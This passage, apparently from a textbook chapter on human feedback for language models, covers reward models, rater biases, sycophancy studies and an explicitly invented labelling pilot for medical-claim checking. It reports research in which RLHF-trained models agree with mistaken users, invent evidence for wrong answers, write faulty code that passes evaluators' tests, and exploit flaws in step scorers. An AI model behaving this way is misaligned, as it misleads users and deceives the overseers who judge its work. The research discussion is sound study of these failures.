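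A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them is doubtful, at 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Another reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, which a program can check without labellers.

GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The step-based model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the answer-based model and 61.3% for a vote among the solutions.

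The answer-based model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, and the labellers who judged steps had mostly seen wrong solutions that looked convincing. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, and step labels still worked better. The large reward model supplied the labels this time, since human labels would have cost too much. The comparison therefore shows that feedback on steps is more informative than feedback on answers when the same judge provides both. The researchers used the rewards only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

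*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained against step scores can learn to exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) describes research finding that step-scoring reward models usually do poorly on problems harder than those in the standard collections. Human marking of steps is also expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it reliable but hard to scale. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), others now produce step labels automatically or use formal verification tools, but outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. For example, an assistant booking a trip may take a step that looks wasteful but proves useful if the flight is cancelled.

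### Choosing the weights

A developer who splits a judgement into parts has to decide how much each part counts. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of their model that differed only in the weight on relevance. The table shows each version's scores from their reward models. The scores for relevance and facts are the shares of text without a predicted error. Higher is better for all three scores, including completeness.

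| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

All three versions learned from the same human labels. A user in a hurry might prefer the version in the top row, and a student the one in the bottom row. The raters have already judged relevance, facts and completeness as they were asked to. More labels can't settle which version is best, because that is a value judgement about what users should get.

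Developers can also make the parts explicit in a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer to a prompt should contain, with points for each item. Anything missing from the list earns no points. For a user who describes sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining possible causes and 1 for plain language. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance gets 5 points, and one that explains the causes in plain language but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 4. If the ambulance item were worth 3 points, the second answer would win, even though every rater had ticked the same boxes.

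Combining the scores also involves a judgement. During training, Sparrow's rule score was the average over all the rules, so a threat counted no more than a claim to have feelings. If a reply has a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and complies perfectly with the rest, the average is 0.96. To choose between finished replies, Glaese and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities and took the 23rd root, which gives 0.82, so a single near-certain violation lowers the score more.

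Asking for one overall rating doesn't avoid the problem, because raters then apply their own weights. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated those weights. One group of crowd workers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to notice.

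### Confident wording

To show that raters' habits shape an assistant, researchers need evidence that raters reward a behaviour and that training on their ratings makes the behaviour more common. The first is much easier to test.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertive wording affects human ratings. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or unsure, and asked workers to mark errors in the answers. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Workers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in normal ones, and fewer in answers that sounded unsure. This is good evidence that tone affects ratings, although the researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard.

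The overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assured.

There is less evidence about training. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same rated quality. The two models differ in size, training data and much else, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

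### Agreement with the user

An assistant is *sycophantic* if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but a preference of that size can grow considerably, as calculated at the start of this section.

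These findings are correlations in existing data and depend on GPT-4's descriptions. In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the test shows that false answers can fool people but does not show that people like flattery.

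The reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. It also scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections in 95% of cases, but that comparison was uneven because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model.

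Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't be the only cause. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others, accounting for whether the user was right. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Earlier analyses could therefore have counted some justified agreement as sycophancy. How much the ratings favoured agreement also varied with the subject and the way they were collected, which suggests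 that a developer can reduce this bias by changing how it designs the labelling.

### Answers that persuade without being right

The best test of both steps compares the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one answering questions about long texts and the other writing programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements on this kind of task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

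New evaluators then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted an output as correct, how often they judged wrongly, and how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in acceptance | Wrong judgements, before and after | Rise in acceptance of wrong outputs |
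|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. According to their comments, the trained model picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but false. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

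The same model answered before and after training, so the change must come from the training. This makes the evidence stronger than a comparison between different companies' models. The evaluators were not the people whose judgements had trained the reward models, so the assistant had learned something that works on people in general.

The experiment with programs is a less direct test of human ratings. Wen and colleagues did not have enough ratings, so they based the reward on the two easiest automatic tests for each problem. They chose this method because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The method's results matched human judgements almost as closely as two people matched each other. The models had about seven billion weights, far fewer than current assistants. A small model may be easier to train to sound right than to solve harder problems, and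 a more capable one might gain more in accuracy. But raters with three minutes per answer would still reward wrong answers when they can't find the errors.

### Favourite words

Human ratings may also have influenced which words assistants use. Chatbots use some words, such as "delve", far more than people do, and *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers whether ratings are the cause. The researchers had a language model write short scientific abstracts with and without 21 such words, then asked 201 people in India which version they preferred. They chose India because companies publish little about who rates their models' answers. "Delve" appeared in the first sentence in half of the 30 main pairs, so the researchers analysed those pairs separately.

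*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) also examines how human feedback influences word overuse. Asking people to choose between texts can show that they prefer certain words. To show that this preference caused the overuse, researchers would also have to train the same model on ratings with and without that preference.

### Raters who want different things

A single reward model works badly when raters want different things. Suppose 60% prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. The reward model learns that short answers are slightly better, and with *β* = 0.1 the assistant gives everyone short answers 98% of the time. In their review of earlier work, Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a related 2023 argument by Siththaranjan and colleagues that merging preferences favours the majority and ignores minorities.

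One response is to let the reward depend on the user. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues trained reward models that infer the type of user and score answers accordingly. According to the same review, these models did 10–25% better than existing methods when users' preferences diverged. Adapting the reward to the user makes sense for length or tone, but for factual questions it could make sycophancy worse. A reward model that has learned that a user dislikes correction would give higher scores to answers that leave the user's mistake alone.

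Plain comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. If 60% of raters find a joke about illness mildly amusing and 40% find it cruel, the reward model gets the same 60–40 split as for short and detailed answers. Asking raters how much better the chosen answer is, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did, would record the difference. The developer would still have to decide how many mildly amused users outweigh one who is hurt.

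## Testing a labelling design before collecting the full dataset

A requester with a large dataset to label should first try the candidate designs on a small part of it, because general findings don't show which design will suit a new task. Splitting the work into small questions helped with some tasks and hurt with others, and the same screen layout had opposite effects in two studies.

The following project is invented, and so are its results. A company wants a small classifier that flags chatbot answers containing medical claims that their sources don't support. It has 20,000 answers to label and two designs in mind:

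- Overall question: the labeller sees the user's question, the chatbot's answer and links to its sources, and says whether the answer contains an unsupported medical claim.
- Split design: a program lists the claims in the answer and shows a passage from the source beside each one. The labeller says whether the passage supports the claim. If any claim fails, a fixed rule marks the whole answer as unsupported.

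### Expert labels first

Before asking experts for labels, the company has to define "unsupported". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) divided 3,474 of Google's AI-written health summaries into 24,060 statements. An automatic checker judged that 52.9% of the statements it could score were not supported by the pages they cited. Another fifth of all statements were factual but had no citation, and labellers need to know whether to count those. A quotation also often supports only part of a medical claim, so *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports separate strict and lenient figures. The company decides to count partly supported claims and claims without a citation as unsupported.

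Two doctors then label 400 answers independently and discuss the ones they disagree on. At five minutes per answer, the labelling takes them a combined 67 hours, not counting the discussions. Their labels won't be perfect. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), doctors agreed with one another on average 85.2% of the time about whether a source supported a statement. According to research cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), medical experts may also read a claim into a text because they already know it is true. The company therefore asks the doctors to mark the passage that supports each claim.

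The doctors find 280 supported answers and 120 unsupported ones. They sort the unsupported answers into two types of 60 each:

- Wrong as stated: for example, the answer gives a dose that appears nowhere in the source.
- Wrong for this user: a parent asks what to give a ten-month-old with a cough, and the chatbot replies that honey soothes coughs. The source says so too, but only for children over the age of one.

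A table in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, takes roughly 60 cases. Only unsupported answers count as cases here, so 60 answers of that type are just about enough. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 245.

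The 400 answers should also come from 400 different user questions, because answers to the same question tend to go wrong in the same way. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which had 48 chatbot responses for each medical question, accounted for this when calculating how many responses people needed to check.

The program that lists the claims needs its own check. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* found that all 330 statements its program extracted were in the answers, and that the program missed only six. But in *MedScore* (2025), 81.3% of the claims that a general-purpose method produced from three chatbot answers were faulty.

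### How many labels, and from how many people

Suppose the company wants to be able to notice if one design produces 27% "unsupported" labels and the other 33%. That is about the gap between the lowest and highest shares of hate speech labels in the five layouts tested by Kern and colleagues. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting a real one of this size. If every label were independent, the number needed per design would be

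(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.67) / (0.33 − 0.27)² ≈ 910.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

But labels from one person are not independent. A strict labeller is strict on all her answers, so 50 labels from her contain less information than one label each from 50 people. The *within-labeller correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from lasting differences between labellers. If each person gives *B* labels, the number of labels has to rise by a factor of

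1 + (*B* − 1)ρ,

an approximation that Anglin takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With 50 labels each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The company needs about 910 × 3.45 ≈ 3,140 labels per design, which means 63 labellers.

| Labels per person | Labels needed, ρ = 0.05 | People needed | Labels needed, ρ = 0.10 | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,320 | 132 | 1,730 | 173 |
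| 20 | 1,770 | 89 | 2,640 | 132 |
| 50 | 3,140 | 63 | 5,370 | 108 |
| 100 | 5,410 | 55 | 9,920 | 100 |

Hiring more people reduces the number of labels needed, although each newcomer has to read the instructions. Extra labels can't make up for too few people. With ρ = 0.05, the company needs at least 46 labellers per design, however many answers each one judges. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a benchmark on which three people had rated 290 items. It would take 27 raters to reach the usual standard of reliability, and three raters could not reach it however many items they rated.

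The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and if the true value is higher, the test will need more labels. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed ratings of offensive comments from 262 people who had each given about 50. An analysis that ignored differences between raters found significant effects of age and race. Allowing for those differences made the standard errors about 3.6 times as large, and every significant effect disappeared. Comparing labelling designs raises the same problem, because the design, like a rater's age, is the same for all of one person's labels. Standard errors 3.6 times as large correspond to a correlation of about 0.24, which would raise the requirement to some 11,600 labels per design. People probably differ less about whether a passage supports a claim than about what is offensive, but the company should estimate the correlation from its first few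 dozen labellers before deciding how many labels to collect.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly cannot replace recruiting people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The company settles on 1,050 answers, including the 400 with expert labels. Each answer gets three labels under each design, which makes 3,150 labels per design. The three labels on an answer aren't independent either, but both designs cover the same answers, so differences between answers largely cancel out in the comparison.

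### Assigning people at random

The simplest way to run the pilot is to post each design as a separate task, but then the two groups of labellers might not be comparable. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) posted versions of their highlighting task separately and collected 6,993 answers from 631 workers. Thirty-eight per cent of the contributions were unusable for a fair comparison because workers had returned to do more, and 30% of workers had switched between versions. Nearly half the answers came from three countries. When the researchers ran one version twice, the time per answer dropped from 24 to 14 seconds, even among workers new to the task.

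The company therefore posts a single advertisement with one hourly rate. A program randomly assigns each person to a design and turns away anyone who has already taken part. Both designs run at the same hours over several days, with a limit on how many people can come from any one country. The company also counts how many people drop out of each design, because a tedious design may keep only patient people.

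In each design, 39 people label the 650 training answers and another 24 label the 400 test answers, which also have expert labels, so nobody's labelling habits appear in both sets. Each person labels 50 answers.

### More agreement, worse labels

The table compares the two designs on the 400 answers with expert labels.

| | Overall question | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
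| Correct on supported answers | 84% | 93% |
| Correct on answers wrong as stated | 75% | 92% |
| Correct on answers wrong for this user | 65% | 12% |
| Correct on all answers, single labels | 80% | 81% |
| Correct on all answers, majority of three | 89% | 84% |
| Average time per answer | 96 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Cost per label at $15 an hour | $0.40 | $0.60 |

The split design has twice the alpha and slightly more accurate single labels, but its labellers nearly always miss answers that are wrong for the user who asked. For example, they see the claim "Honey soothes coughs" beside a passage that confirms it, but the screen doesn't mention the baby or the age limit. All three labellers usually make the same mistake, so a majority vote gets only 4% of these answers right. Labellers who answer the overall question make more mistakes, but a vote removes many of them because they are scattered.

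Detailed questions can raise agreement between labellers. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agreed more about whether a long summary was faithful to its source when they judged the summary in small pieces. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judged answers to clinical questions. Detailed labelling raised their agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3, perhaps because it is hard to judge one sentence's relevance without considering the whole answer. Neither result shows whether the labels were right.

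Asking labellers whether the task was clear wouldn't have exposed the problem. Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical project that pilots several versions of its instructions and chooses the one with the least reported confusion. This is a sensible way to find unclear wording, but the honey question looks clear to someone who doesn't know about the baby.

### Testing every model on every set of labels

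Next the company trains the same small model separately on each design's labels for the 650 training answers. The starting model, the settings and the input (the user's question, the chatbot's answer and the source text) stay the same. Following Kern and colleagues, the company keeps the three labels per answer separate and averages the results of ten training runs. It then tests both models on the other 400 answers against three sets of labels: the majority labels from each design and the experts' labels.

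| Model trained on | Matches overall-question labels | Matches split-design labels | Matches expert labels | Finds answers wrong for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-question labels | 81% | 80% | 83% | 36 of 60 |
| Split-design labels | 79% | 93% | 80% | 3 of 60 |

If the company had tested each model only on labels from its own design, the split design would have won by 93% to 81%. The second model has learned to ignore who is asking, and its own test labels count the resulting answers as correct. Against the expert labels it is three points behind, which could easily be chance with 400 answers, but the difference between 36 and 3 in the last column is too large to be chance.

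Two models can also differ because different people supplied the labels, even if the design was the same. To measure this, the company could recruit a second group of 63 people for the overall question, for $1,260, and train a third model on their labels. If the first and third models differ as much as the first and second, the pilot has not shown an effect of the design. The company skips the extra group because the gap on answers that are wrong for this user is so large, but the group would be worth paying for if the difference were subtler.

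### Choosing a design

The company also uses the pilot's results to improve the split design. It adds the user's question at the top of the screen, shows longer passages from the source, and ends with a new question: "Does the answer as a whole suggest anything to this user that the sources don't support?" It tests this version with new labellers and 400 new answers that the doctors have labelled. The old answers inspired the changes, so reusing them would overstate how well the new version works.

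Single labels are now right on 90% of supported answers, 92% of answers that are wrong as stated and 68% of those that are wrong for this user. Each label takes 160 seconds and costs 67 cents. Three of these labels cost as much as five labels for the overall question, so the company compares both options. The pilot collected only three labels per answer, so the row for five votes is a calculation that assumes independent mistakes.

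| Design | Cost of 20,000 answers | Supported answers | Wrong as stated | Wrong for this user | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall question, three votes | $24,000 | 93% | 84% | 72% | 89% |
| Overall question, five votes | $40,000 | 97% | 90% | 76% | 93% |
| Revised split, three votes | $40,000 | 97% | 98% | 76% | 94% |

The company chooses the revised split. Compared with the cheapest option, it pays about $15 for each wrong label it avoids. The advantage over five votes is much less certain, because the gap between 98% and 90% is only five answers out of 60 (59 versus 54). But five votes would probably do worse in practice than in the table. The split design also records which claim failed. A company with only $24,000 would do better to keep the overall question than to use the split design with fewer votes.

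Each answer here needs its own label, so labellers need to check every claim in it. If one claim out of seven is unsupported, a labeller who checks three at random will come across it only 43% of the time. *CQA-Eval* found that detailed labels for part of the material gave comparable results at half the cost, but that works for estimating how good a chatbot is on average.

### What to record

Anyone who later trains on the 20,000 labels will need to know how the company collected them. Some details can't be reconstructed afterwards, so the company should save them from the first day of the pilot.

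| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Screenshots or code for every screen | Seeing whether labellers had the user's question in front of them |
| The order of answers and questions for each labeller | Checking whether people became stricter or more careless as they went on |
| The full instructions, with the date of every change | Finding the labels that depend on a rule the company later dropped |
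| A random ID number for each labeller | Estimating ρ, and keeping the same person out of both training and test data |
| The date and time of every label | Separating a change in labellers from a change in the answers |
| Every individual label, including rejected ones, and the merging rule | Trying another way of merging, or training on the split votes |

*CrowdWorkSheets* covers matters that such records leave out. Its 25 questions are in five groups, on the wording of the task, the choice of labellers, the platform and pay, the analysis of the labels, and the release and upkeep of the dataset. One is whether the people whom a model will affect are represented among the labellers. Another is what changes could make the labels less useful. For medical claims, one such change would be a new treatment guideline. Díaz and colleagues also warn that publishing labellers' personal details can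 make them identifiable. None of the questions covers screen layout, the order of questions or the dates of collection, so a requester who only fills in the form would not record some of the things that changed the labels in the layout experiments.

The checklist in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) includes the interface and the dates. The researchers looked for such details in reports of 171 crowdsourcing experiments. Only 61.4% of the reports gave the instructions explicitly, 27.5% mentioned a pilot, 14.6% gave the date of the experiment and 8.8% provided the resulting data. Some links to supporting material had already stopped working, so storing the screens and instructions with the labels is safer.

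The labels from the first version of the split design also need a record. Without one, a colleague who found those 3,150 labels a year later would see that their alpha was twice as high as the other design's and might well add them to the training data.
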